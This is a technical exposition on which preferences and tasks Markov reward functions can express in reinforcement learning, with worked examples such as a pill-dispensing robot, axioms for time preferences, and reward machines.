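The looser standard fails too, because two acceptable policies that each beat both unacceptable ones would have a larger sum than the unacceptable pair. An ordering of the four possible histories of a single day also fails. Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount factor or the effects of the actions doesn't help either. The difficulty disappears only if the state also records whether the patient has already had a pill that day.

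If the patient needs *at least* one pill a day, a Markov reward can meet only the looser standard. Making the three acceptable policies tie would again make the fourth optimal, but a reward for every pill ranks two pills above one and one above none.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) summarizes the 2021 result as holding in every finite environment. That is too strong, since the original theorem establishes only that some environments have tasks no Markov reward can express. In an environment with only one state, for example, a designer can make any set of actions optimal by giving a reward of 1 for each of them and 0 for the rest.

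### Opposite corners of a rectangle

The proof works because a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of rewards:

$$V^\pi = \sum_{s,a} \rho^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a), \qquad \rho^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).$$

The weight $\rho^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are these weights. The points for all policies fill a flat-sided solid with deterministic policies at its corners, and each reward is a linear function on the solid.

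For the pill robot, the solid is a rectangle with the two acceptable policies at opposite corners. A linear function that is highest at two opposite corners of a rectangle has the same value everywhere on it.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that two rewards, each with a minimum return, can express this task. The first reward is 1 each time the robot withholds a pill (action 2), and its return must be at least 2. The second is −1 each time, and its return must be at least −8. The discounted number of withheld pills must therefore lie between 2 and 8. With a discount factor of 0.9, that number is 0 for two pills a day, 10 for none, 4.7 for morning only and 5.3 for evening only, so the limits admit exactly the acceptable policies.

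### Permission in one state can't depend on another

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a Markov reward can make a set of policies optimal, and no others, if and only if the set is defined by a list of permitted actions for each state. The set must contain every policy that uses only permitted actions, including those that choose among them at random. A policy counts as optimal here only if it is optimal from every state.

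The pill robot's task breaks the rule because whether it may give a pill in the evening depends on what it did in the morning. "Always move in the same direction" breaks it too. If an agent on a grid may start in any square, and the four policies of always moving left, right, up or down are all optimal, then every move is optimal in every square, so wandering about is optimal too. Similarly, no reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would be just as good.

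If the agent in the direction task always starts in the middle square, a reward of 1 for each outward move along the row and column through that square leads it to pick a direction and keep to it. By Abel and colleagues' definition, no Markov reward can express the task even then, but only because a policy also specifies moves in squares that the agent never visits.

They give a simpler case, in which the agent can never reach the second of two states. If the only acceptable policy takes action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the second, no reward can realize the task, because changing the action in the second state doesn't affect the return. This failure matters less than the pill robot's, since the designer gets the behavior she wanted anyway.

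### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

Because returns are linear in the rewards, a computer can check whether a given task is expressible in a known environment. Abel and colleagues use a *linear program*, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

1. Find the *fringe*, which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
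2. Calculate the weights $\rho^\pi$ for every acceptable policy and every fringe policy.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same return, and every fringe policy to have a return lower by at least $\varepsilon$.
4. Choose the rewards that make $\varepsilon$ as large as possible. If it is positive, these rewards realize the task. If it can't be positive, no Markov reward does.

The program can ignore the other unacceptable policies because any policy in an MDP can be turned into an optimal one by changing the action in one state at a time, without ever lowering the return. If an unacceptable policy were optimal, such a path to it from an acceptable policy would have to enter the fringe, where returns are lower. The optimal policies are therefore all acceptable, and any path to one from an unacceptable policy goes through the fringe. So no unacceptable policy can have a higher return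 than the best fringe policy.

With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, but each differs from only 8 others in exactly one state. If two policies are acceptable, the fringe contains at most 16 of the 79 unacceptable policies. In the pill example, the fringe consists of giving two pills and giving none, and the constraints require $\varepsilon$ to be zero or less.

The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem if rewards can be any numbers. If they must be 0 or 1, deciding whether some reward realizes a given ordering of policies is NP-hard.

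Abel and colleagues also tested a reward from this program on a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent sometimes slips sideways. Under the two acceptable policies, which were extremely cautious, the agent made a safe sideways move in squares next to the fire and relied on slipping to make progress. An agent trained with the designed reward quickly learned one of these policies, whereas training with the usual reward, 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, led to slightly different behavior.

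### How common are inexpressible tasks?

To estimate this, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting and ran the program on each set. By default, each set contained two policies, and the environment had four states, three actions, random transition probabilities and a discount factor of 0.95. They varied six features of the environment or the task, one at a time.

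In nearly every setting, some tasks were inexpressible. The expressible share fell as the number of acceptable policies grew, and fell most strikingly as those policies became more dissimilar. To control the dissimilarity, the researchers started with a random policy and tossed a weighted coin in each state to decide whether the next policy should take a different action there. They warn that the trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

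The rule about permitted actions explains why dissimilarity matters. If two policies differ in one state, a reward can permit both actions there. If they differ in three states, there are eight ways to combine their actions, and making the two policies optimal makes the other six optimal too. So when the agent can reach every state, a reward can single out a pair of policies only if they differ in exactly one state. For any policy in the standard environment, 8 of the 80 possible partners meet this condition. But designers don't pick acceptable policies at random, so this fraction doesn't show how often they will want a set of policies that no reward can single out.

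### Several goals at once

Skalse and Abate mostly require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including randomized ones, which is stricter than requiring it to identify a set of acceptable policies.

Their first result concerns agents with several rewards, such as one for speed and one for safety. A single reward can replace them only if the agent's objective ranks policies by a weighted sum of the separate returns. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes putting safety first and using speed only to break ties. It also excludes maximizing whichever return is lower, meeting as many targets as possible, and maximizing speed subject to a minimum level of safety.

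Suppose a relief agency can send each day's food to a northern or a southern village, and judges each policy by the lower of the two villages' expected totals. Always sending food north gives the villages expected totals of 10 and 0, and always sending it south gives 0 and 10. Tossing a fair coin each day gives both villages an expected total of 5, so the coin is best. But under any single Markov reward, the return from tossing the coin is the average of the returns from the other two policies, so it can't be higher than both.

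The proof uses the same geometry as before. The separate returns and the return of the single reward are all linear functions of the weights $\rho^\pi$, so if the single return depends only on the separate ones, it must be a linear function of them. Skalse and Abate compare this to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Under his assumptions, if a group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, the group's utility is a weighted sum of theirs.

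### A sure 5 or an even chance of 11

An agent that maximizes expected return prefers an even chance of 11 or 0, worth 5.5 on average, to a sure 5, but many people would prefer the sure 5. Economists usually model this risk aversion by applying a concave function to the payoff, such as a square root or logarithm, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before.

A designer might hope to find a second Markov reward whose return is a concave function of the first. Skalse and Abate prove that this is impossible in general. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all histories alike, then their returns satisfy

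$$G_1 = b\,G_2 + a \quad\text{with } b > 0.$$

This changes the zero point and the unit but not attitudes to risk. The discount factor matters because the proof relies on histories that split the total discounted weight of their steps between two actions in any proportion. At 0.5, the steps have weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and a selection of these can add up to any number from 0 to 2, just as binary digits can represent any fraction.

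A Markov reward can't produce this kind of risk aversion because whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on past winnings. Suppose an agent maximizes the expected square root of its total winnings, without discounting. If it has won nothing, the sure 5 is worth $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ and the gamble $\tfrac12\sqrt{11} \approx 1.66$, so it takes the 5. If it has already won 100, the sure 5 gives $\sqrt{105} \approx 10.25$ and the gamble $\tfrac12(\sqrt{111} + \sqrt{100}) \approx 10.27$, so it gambles. A Markov reward can't produce both choices as strict preferences unless the state includes the winnings.

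If the agent faces these options only once, the designer can avoid this problem by lowering the reward for the best result from 11 to 9, which makes the gamble worth 4.5. More generally, if only one path leads to each state, the designer can use the rewards to apply any function to the return. Skalse and Abate accept this exception but object that the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the same reward would produce different behavior in other environments.

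### Being able to go back

"You should always be able to return to the start state" is a reasonable instruction about what the agent could do, and it doesn't require the agent to go back. Whether the agent satisfies it depends on the environment's transition probabilities as well as on what actually happens. Skalse and Abate call such tasks *modal*.

In any one known environment, a Markov reward can express the task of avoiding rooms the agent can't leave. If the door of room B locks behind anyone who enters, the designer can penalize entering B. But if the faulty door is on room C in another building, that penalty keeps the agent out of a safe room and doesn't stop it from getting locked in C. Skalse and Abate prove that no single Markov reward expresses a modal task in every environment if the task really depends on the transition probabilities.

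This limitation is weaker than the one in the pill example, which arises within a single known environment. Skalse and Abate reply that listing every dangerous state by hand defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, because designers want agents to learn in environments that nobody has fully described. The instruction is also useful when engineers train a robot in simulation and then deploy it in the real world, where doors may work differently.

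Abel and colleagues give a related example with rewards that depend only on states. An agent should take action 1 in the first room and action 2 in the second. In one building, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other room, so a reward for being in the first room works. In another building, the actions have the opposite effects, so the reward has to favor the second room. No single reward of this kind works in both buildings.

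### Why one good policy may not be enough

A designer might reply that she needs to express only one acceptable policy, not all of them. Any single deterministic memoryless policy is optimal under a reward of 0 for following it and −1 for each departure from it. Skalse and Abate concede this and call the problem "rather trivial" if a task is just one such policy. The reward resembles the one Shah used for the twitching robot, but because it is Markov, it works only for memoryless policies.

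They answer that training in a complex environment rarely finds an optimal policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce. Suppose the designer of the pill robot chooses the morning-only policy and penalizes departures from it, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Policy | Pills a day | Return |
|---|---|---|
| morning only | 1 | 0 |
| morning and evening | 2 | −4.7 |
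| never | 0 | −5.3 |
| evening only | 1 | −10 |

The evening-only policy is just as good for the patient, but it ranks last because it departs from the chosen policy twice a day. A robot that had learned the evening-only policy would raise its return by switching to two pills a day or none. This reward is safe only if training finds the policy at the top of the table. In an environment with two states, training surely would, but a designer who could rely on that could also program the policy directly.

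### Two visits to the same state

The limits on Markov rewards have a consequence that an observer can see in behavior. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected return available from state $s$. Taking action $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally afterwards is worth

$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\bigr].$$

The time and the agent's earlier history don't appear in this formula, so an agent can act optimally with a memoryless policy that chooses an action with the highest $Q^*$ in each state.

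Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that no policy with a memory does better than the best memoryless policy. Suppose a policy uses the whole history to choose one action in state $s$, then receives $V^*$ of the next state. It gets at most $V^*(s)$, because that is the maximum over all actions. The same bound holds for two steps, three steps and so on, and the discounted value of everything after those steps shrinks to zero as their number grows.

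RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem* reaches the same conclusion by a different route, which also shows what a Markov reward can't distinguish. For any policy and starting state, some memoryless policy has the same weights $\rho$, and therefore the same expected return under every Markov reward. Suppose the pill robot gives a pill every other morning, starting with the first, and never in the evening. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that gives a pill each morning with about 55 percent probability has the same weights. So no Markov reward on the time of day ranks strict alternation above giving pills at random with that probability, even if the patient needs a pill exactly every other day.

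If an optimal agent takes action $a$ on one visit to a state and action $b$ on another, both actions must have the highest $Q^*$, so the agent is indifferent between them. If it strictly prefers a different action on each visit, either the time affects which action is better or the observer's description of the state omits something relevant.

A deadline is the simplest reason for the best action to depend on the time. Suppose the agent in the three rooms has ten free moves, earns 1 for each step it stays in A, and earns 3 if its last move takes it to C. It does best by staying in A nine times and then moving to C. Grand-Clément notes that treating the same room at different steps as different states makes this policy memoryless again.

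Risk aversion can also require an agent to keep track of time. With an exponential utility, past winnings don't affect the choice between gambles, unlike with a square-root utility. But discounting makes later stakes smaller, so the agent becomes less risk-averse as time passes. At a discount factor of 0.9, its effective risk aversion after 20 steps is 12 percent of what it was at the start. *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner, 2026) shows that such an agent may have no optimal memoryless policy. But it always has an optimal policy that stops changing after a finite number of steps, and if its risk aversion is low enough, it has an optimal memoryless policy.

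The inference is harder for agents that compare outcomes in pairs instead of maximizing a reward, because the memoryless policy in Colaço Carr and colleagues' theorem may have to be random. If an agent is always in the same state and prefers paper to rock, scissors to paper and rock to scissors, all equally strongly, its only optimal memoryless policy is to choose among the three at random with equal probability. Its actions then vary between visits even though it isn't indifferent between them and has neither a clock nor a hidden variable.

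If an agent does maximize a Markov reward, an experimenter could test which explanation applies. If the agent is indifferent, a tiny bonus for one action should make it choose that action on both visits. If it has a clock, its choice should change with the step number even when everything else stays the same. If the state is missing a variable, its choice at a given step number should change with its past, as it does for a gambler who has already won 100.

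## When can preferences over histories be written as a Markov reward?

The pill robot's designer knew which environment her robot would work in. A more general question is which preferences over histories a Markov reward can represent in every environment. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed an optimistic answer. His *reward hypothesis* is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal.

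Bowling and colleagues set out to find the exact conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a ranking of lotteries over finite histories. An agent prefers one policy to another if, from some step onwards, it always prefers the histories the first policy has produced so far. For example, it prefers a plan with a reward of −5 at the start and then 2 a day to doing nothing, because the plan's total is higher from the third day on. This definition covers discounted rewards, average rewards and tasks that end, though it leaves two policies unranked if their totals keep overtaking each other forever.

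If the ranking meets the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, the change in utility at each step can serve as a reward, but that reward may depend on the whole past. A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom.

### The fifth axiom

The axiom concerns the strength of preferences, which we can express by ranking lotteries, without referring to utilities. If a traveller prefers a concert to a film by exactly as much as she prefers a walk to a nap, she is indifferent between a coin toss for the concert or the nap and a coin toss for the film or the walk. If the first preference is half as strong as the second, she is indifferent between a lottery with a 2/3 chance of the concert and a 1/3 chance of the nap and a lottery with a 2/3 chance of the film and a 1/3 chance of the walk.

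Bowling and colleagues use such lotteries to compare a preference with the same preference after one extra step. Let $t \cdot A$ stand for step $t$ followed by lottery $A$. *Temporal γ-indifference* requires each step $t$ to have a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries $A$ and $B$,

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A,$$

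where $\sim$ means that the agent is indifferent. In terms of utilities, this is

$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,\bigl[u(A)-u(B)\bigr].$$

Taking step $t$ first can weaken or erase the preference between $A$ and $B$, or leave it unchanged, but cannot reverse it. If $\gamma$ is 1 for every step, the agent doesn't mind which of two prospects it has to wait for. Suppose a traveller has an even chance of a concert or a visit to the dentist, and must take a train ride before one of them. If $\gamma$ for the train ride is 1, she doesn't care which one she delays, but if it is less than 1, she would rather delay the dentist.

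Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward $r$ and discount $\gamma$ represent them through the recursion

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where the empty history has a utility of 0. To derive the recursion from the axiom, let $B$ be the empty history and let $r(t)$ be the utility of step $t$ on its own. The equation for utilities then becomes the recursion. Conversely, if the recursion holds, $u(t\cdot A)-\gamma(t)u(A)$ equals $r(t)$ whatever $A$ is, and the axiom follows. They have also published a formal version of the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean.

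Over three steps, the recursion gives

$$u = r(t_1)+\gamma(t_1)\,r(t_2)+\gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)\,r(t_3).$$

This is the usual discounted sum, except that the discount factor can differ from step to step. A factor of 0 marks the end of a task, because nothing after that step counts.

If a designer's preferences meet the axioms, she can work out the reward and the discount $\gamma$ from the utilities of very short histories. For example, if one day of hiking has a utility of 10 and two days have a utility of 19, then $19 = 10 + 10\gamma$, so $\gamma$ is 0.9. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that does this for every step. It measures each utility by comparing the history with lotteries over the best and worst histories.

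### A banana after an apple

Someone prefers an apple to a banana, but once she has eaten an apple she would rather have a banana next. Let her utilities be 3 for an apple, 2 for a banana, 5 for an apple and then a banana, and 4 for two apples. The axiom would require

$$4-5=\gamma\,(3-2),$$

so $\gamma$ would have to be −1. No number between 0 and 1 fits, and no Markov reward on the fruit she eats can represent her preferences. Yet they form a transitive ranking with a perfectly good utility function, so they meet the first four axioms.

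The pill robot's task breaks the fifth axiom in the same way, because however the designer ranks the two evening actions on their own, one of the two possible mornings reverses that ranking. Abel and colleagues' example of a state that the agent never reaches fails for a different reason, which is that its policies produce identical histories. By Bowling and colleagues' definition, someone with preferences over histories cannot prefer one of these policies to another.

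Whether a preference counts as a violation also depends on what each step records. Bowling and colleagues allow the reward to depend on the designer's observations, which may include more than the agent's. For example, a designer who can see whether there is an apple core on the plate can choose to reward a banana only when there is one.

### From constant discounting to reward multipliers

Koopmans (1960) had studied similar conditions much earlier. *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* considers preferences over infinite streams of consumption, with no element of chance. One of its postulates, *stationarity*, requires that if two streams begin with the same consumption, their ranking stays the same when that first period is removed and every later period moves one earlier. Another excludes complementarity between periods, so what someone eats today can't affect what she would like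 tomorrow. From these and a few other postulates, Koopmans derived a preference for having good things earlier, at least for broad classes of streams. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* describes stationarity, which the fruit eater violates, as the most debatable of the postulates.

Koopmans's work led to theories with a constant discount factor. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) argues that a constant factor is too narrow even for reasonable preferences. In the paper's example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with a low, a middle and a high path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Staying forever on the low path is worth 100, on the middle path 0, and on the high path 50.

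To fill in the example, suppose that from the middle path, jumping down at once is worth 80 and jumping one step later is worth 70. From the high path, going straight down to the low path is worth 70, and waiting one step first is worth 60. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards for one step along the middle and high paths must then be

$$70-0.9\cdot 80=-2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 60-0.9\cdot 70=-3.$$

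At these rates, staying on the middle path forever is worth −20 and staying on the high path is worth −30. Both values are wrong, and so is their order. Changing the discount factor doesn't help, because the high path is always worth 10 less than the middle one.

The problem disappears if the factor can vary. For example, each step along the middle path can have a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875, and each step along the high path a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5. Staying on the high path is then worth $25/(1-0.5)=50$, and waiting there one step before going down is worth $25+0.5\cdot 70=60$, as required. The middle path also gets its correct values of 0 and 70.

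Pitis derives this more flexible form from seven axioms. The discount factor can exceed 1 for some steps, as long as there is discounting in the long run. Earlier theorists had ruled this out by assuming that every conceivable sequence of steps has a bounded utility. Pitis objects that an agent needn't have preferences about impossible sequences, such as a chess game in which a player repeats the same pawn move forever.

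A constant factor can still pick out the best policy. Let $U^*(s,a)$ be the true utility of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $U^*(s')$ the highest utility available from the next state. For any discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the reward

$$R(s,a)=U^*(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[U^*(s')\bigr]$$

makes the right policy optimal and gives it the right value. But it may rank other policies wrongly, as on the cliff, where the best plan is to go straight down and the errors concern what happens if the agent stays up. Those errors matter while an agent is still learning.

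In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) reach a similar result by adding one axiom, *memorylessness*, to the original four. It requires that putting the same past in front of two lotteries never changes which one is better. Each step then has a reward and a positive multiplier $m(t)$, which applies to everything that follows. For example, a year of language lessons might have a reward of −5 and double the value of later trips abroad. A trip worth 8 without the lessons would then bring the total to −5 + 2 × 8 = 11. The lessons increase the differences in value between trips but don't change their ranking.

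Stronger axioms give simpler utilities:

| Axiom added to the first four | How the past can affect later preferences | Utility of step $t$ followed by $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | in any way | any function of the whole history |
| memorylessness | strengthen or weaken them | $r(t)+m(t)\,u(h)$ |
| temporal γ-indifference | weaken or erase them | $r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$ |
| additivity | not at all | $r(t)+u(h)$ |
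| path-obliviousness | not at all, and the route doesn't matter either | $\Phi(\text{last state})-\Phi(\text{first state})$ |

*Additivity* fixes every multiplier at 1, so utility is a plain sum of rewards. The language lessons violate it because their multiplier is 2, which is also too high for temporal γ-indifference. *Path-obliviousness* requires two histories with the same first and last states to be equally good. This reduces to final-state utility, and $\Phi$ is a potential like the one in reward shaping. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh think path-obliviousness suits chess, tennis and freestyle swimming, where only the result counts, but not gymnastics, figure skating or diving.

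### Rationality or convenience?

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend memorylessness by analogy with prediction. If the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, they find it reasonable to expect it to contain everything needed to compare possible futures too. This is a sensible rule for designing a model, but the fruit eater, like someone with a habit, needs her memory to decide what she wants, even if she can predict what she will get without it.

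A better test is whether violating the axiom forces people to defeat their own plans, and it does not. Bowling and colleagues point out that independence already implies *sequential consistency*, which means that an agent ranks the continuations of a possible history the same way before and after that history becomes certain. The fruit eater plans to have an apple and then a banana. As long as she remembers eating the apple, she will still want the banana, so a trader who offers her a second apple instead cannot exploit her.

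Pitis also requires agents to keep to their plans, but gets the reward-and-multiplier form only by separately assuming that preferences don't depend on the time or the history. Pitis justifies this assumption partly on practical grounds, since many reinforcement learning agents have no memory and so can't act on preferences that do. Pitis adds that without strong assumptions about preferences, an observer could infer little about future behavior from past behavior. These are good reasons for a designer or an observer to adopt the assumption, but they don't show that an agent who violates it is irrational.

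A group can violate the axiom even if each of its members satisfies it. Pitis studies this in a later paper, *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023). For example, a couple might make decisions by adding up their utilities. One partner discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per day and the other by 0.5. They can have a treat worth 8 to the patient partner or one worth 10 to the impatient partner. Their joint preference reverses if the treat is delayed by a day. The second option wins by 10 to 8 if the treat comes today, but the first wins by 7.2 to 5 if it comes tomorrow.

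So on Monday the couple plan to have the patient partner's treat on Tuesday. If they recalculate from scratch on Tuesday, they will switch to the other treat. They can stick to the plan by keeping Monday's weights, but then their choice depends on when they started, and no Markov reward on the treats represents it. It would be odd to call them irrational for giving equal weight to two people who differ in patience.

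Additive utility also seems to have caught on because it was convenient. The economists Robert Becker and John Boyd write that it dominated research on economic dynamics because it simplified the mathematics, while researchers set aside the question of whether it was plausible. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) reviewed studies of how people make choices over time and concluded that the standard discounted model "has little empirical support" (quoted in Pitis). Pitis replies that people often choose irrationally, so this evidence doesn't settle how they should choose. That is fair, but the fruit eater and the couple aren't making mistakes. The fifth axiom is best understood as a condition for a very convenient model, since an agent that meets it can plan without remembering its past.

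### Relaxing the framework

Haskell keeps the requirement that agents carry out their plans but drops memorylessness. In this theory, an agent can still calculate a plan's value by working backwards, as long as the calculation uses enough of the history. To find how much is enough, Haskell groups together histories that end in the same physical state, are equally good whatever plan follows, and remain so after any further step. The groups record no more of the past than the preferences require. If the fruit eater cared only about which fruit she ate last, and not about how well she had eaten overall, all histories ending in an apple would belong to the same group.

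Other researchers keep the fifth axiom, or something close to it, and give up continuity. A hospital might regard any risk of a fatal accident as worse than no risk, whatever else it could gain. This violates continuity, because no lottery between a very good safe result and a fatal accident is exactly as good as a modest safe result. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that without continuity, utility becomes a list of numbers in order of priority. The agent compares options by their first numbers and looks at the second only if the first are equal.

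*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this to sequences of steps. In the simplest case, the first number depends on the probability of avoiding disaster, and the second on the expected reward if the agent avoids it. The agent compares rewards only when two plans are equally safe, so it prefers a plan with a 99 percent chance of safety and a reward of 1 to one with a 98 percent chance and a reward of 1,000.

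They prove that a memoryless policy can be optimal from every starting state even without continuity. The proof assumes discounting at every level of priority, but their recursion doesn't discount the probability of safety, so the theorem doesn't directly cover their own example over an endless run. They also acknowledge that goals that allow no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice.

Setting a minimum level of safety, unlike putting safety first, violates independence as well as continuity. Suppose a delivery firm wants the highest expected speed for which the expected safety score is at least 0. A careful plan has a speed of 1 and a safety score of 0, a fast plan has 3 and −1, and staying in the depot has 0 and 2. The firm prefers the careful plan to the fast one, because the fast plan's safety score is too low. But a coin toss between the fast plan and the depot meets the minimum, and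 its expected speed of 1.5 beats the 0.5 from a toss between the careful plan and the depot. If the toss selects the fast plan, the firm has to carry out a plan it would have rejected without the toss, so unlike the fruit eater, it violates sequential consistency.

Some goals depend on the total reward but can't be expressed as a sum of rewards. An agent that wants its total to be as close to 5 as possible prefers a total of 4 to a total of 10. But delaying both by one step with a discount factor of 0.5 shrinks them to 2 and 5, which reverses the preference. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) adapts the fifth axiom to a constant discount factor. It shows that preferences over returns that meet the first four axioms also meet this one exactly when discounting all returns doesn't change the ranking. An agent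 can still pursue goals that fail this test if it keeps track of its running total.

### What a reward means

Abel and Ho compare reward functions to a language. The rewards and the rules for combining them are its syntax, and the preferences they express are its meaning. A reward of 7 doesn't express a preference until we specify how rewards are combined. For example, if one plan gives a reward of 7 now and another gives 8 one step later, the second is better without discounting, but with a discount factor of 0.8 the first is better, by 7 to 6.4.

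Two different reward functions can also have the same meaning. Abel and Ho's example is potential-based shaping, which changes the rewards but not the optimal behavior. This is consistent with Bowling and colleagues' theorem, in which the reward is unique apart from its unit. The theorem concerns preferences over all finite histories, including histories that stop in different states, and shaping can change how those histories rank.

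Abel and Ho treat the theorem as a result about what one language for goals can express. They compare it with other such languages on what each can express and how easy each is to compute with. For example, temporal logic can express conditions on the order of events that a Markov reward can't, and it still allows dynamic programming. They suggest that researchers arguably chose the usual rules for combining rewards because these make values easy to calculate. If so, the fruit eater's preferences are meaningful, but stating them requires a richer language.

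## How do reward machines and added memory handle history?

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, developed a richer reward language that lets the designer assign rewards to patterns of events. An algorithm then builds an ordinary MDP whose states record enough of the past to make those rewards Markov, so the agent can plan with standard methods.

### From patterns of events to a larger state

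A *non-Markovian reward decision process* is an MDP whose rewards may depend on earlier events. Its transitions still depend only on the current state and action, as in an ordinary MDP.

Bacchus and colleagues describe these rewards in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "previously" and "since" to ordinary logic. One possible formula is "the robot is serving coffee, and somebody has asked for coffee since it last served any." In *Representing Rewards with PLTL*, the designer lists pairs of a formula and a number, and the agent receives the sum of the numbers whose formulas are true of the history so far.

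Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017) give a similar example. If the state records whether somebody has told the robot to bring coffee, a reward for obeying becomes Markov. They see the main difficulty as adding as little to the state as possible, because most solution methods slow down as the number of states grows.

Leaving the record out of the state can reduce the reward a robot earns. Suppose somebody asks for coffee on half of all mornings, serving a requested cup earns 10 points, and making any cup loses 4. If the state omits the request, making coffee is worth $0.5 \times 10 - 4 = 1$ on average, so the robot learns to make it every morning. If requests came on only 30 percent of mornings, it would learn never to make any. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes both outcomes. When requests come on half of mornings and the state includes them, the robot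 makes coffee only when somebody wants it and averages 3 points a morning instead of 1.

The same paper mentions a reward for serving food only if the robot has washed its hands and done nothing to dirty them since. A single yes-or-no record of whether the hands are clean is enough memory to compute the reward. This record describes a present fact, so the reward depended on history only because the original state left that fact out.

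### What a reward machine is

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, develop an idea they had introduced in 2018. A *reward machine* is a finite automaton, a device with a limited number of internal states that moves between them when certain events happen. It consists of:

- a finite set of machine states $u$, with a starting state and possibly some final states in which the task ends;
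- a set of events that the agent can detect, such as reaching the coffee;
- a rule $\delta_u$ that gives the next machine state;
- a rule $\delta_r$ that gives the reward.

A *labelling function* $L$ connects the machine to the environment by listing the events that occur when action $a$ takes the agent from $s$ to $s'$. At each step,

$$u_{t+1} = \delta_u\bigl(u_t, L(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\bigr), \qquad r_t = \delta_r\bigl(u_t, L(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\bigr).$$

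In a more general version, the machine state selects a whole Markov reward function for the step instead of a single number.

In the paper's main example, a robot must fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The reward machine needs two states besides the final one.

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no coffee | reaches the coffee | has coffee | 0 |
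| no coffee | steps on a decoration | end | 0 |
| has coffee | reaches the office | end | 1 |
| has coffee | steps on a decoration | end | 0 |

After any other event, the machine stays in the same state and the reward is 0. Reaching the office without coffee therefore earns nothing.

Two machine states are also enough for the pill robot. The machine records whether the patient had a pill that morning. In the evening, it rewards the robot for giving a pill if the patient hasn't had one and for withholding it otherwise.

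### The same hall, two different actions

The agent chooses actions based on the *combined state* $(s,u)$, which is the environment's state and the machine's state together. Suppose a hall leads to three rooms: a kitchen with the coffee, an office, and an alcove with a vase on the floor. Each room leads only back to the hall. The table shows the return from each move in the hall, assuming the robot acts optimally afterwards and the discount factor is 0.9.

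| Combined state | To the kitchen | To the office | To the alcove |
|---|---|---|---|
| (hall, no coffee) | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0 |
| (hall, has coffee) | 0.81 | 1 | 0 |

From the hall, the robot should go to the kitchen if it doesn't have the coffee yet and to the office if it does. If its policy depended only on the room and always chose the same door, it would never deliver the coffee. The best room-only policy would choose between the kitchen and the office with equal probability on each visit to the hall, for an expected return of 0.57, compared with 0.81 for a policy that also depends on whether the robot has the coffee.

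Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a policy on the combined states has the same expected return in the enlarged MDP as in the original task, so the general results about Markov rewards apply to the combined states. One of these results is that some memoryless policy is optimal. An observer who sees only the rooms will find that the robot strictly prefers different doors on different visits, because the observer's state is missing a variable.

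### One experience, several lessons

Standard learning algorithms can run on the combined states without any changes. In *Q-learning*, for example, the agent keeps an estimate $q(s,u,a)$ of the return from each action in each combined state. After a step that earns $r$ and leads to $(s',u')$, it moves the estimate part of the way towards what it has just observed:

$$q(s,u,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,q(s,u,a) + \alpha\Bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',u',a')\Bigr].$$

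The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. If the step ends the task, the term with $\gamma$ drops out.

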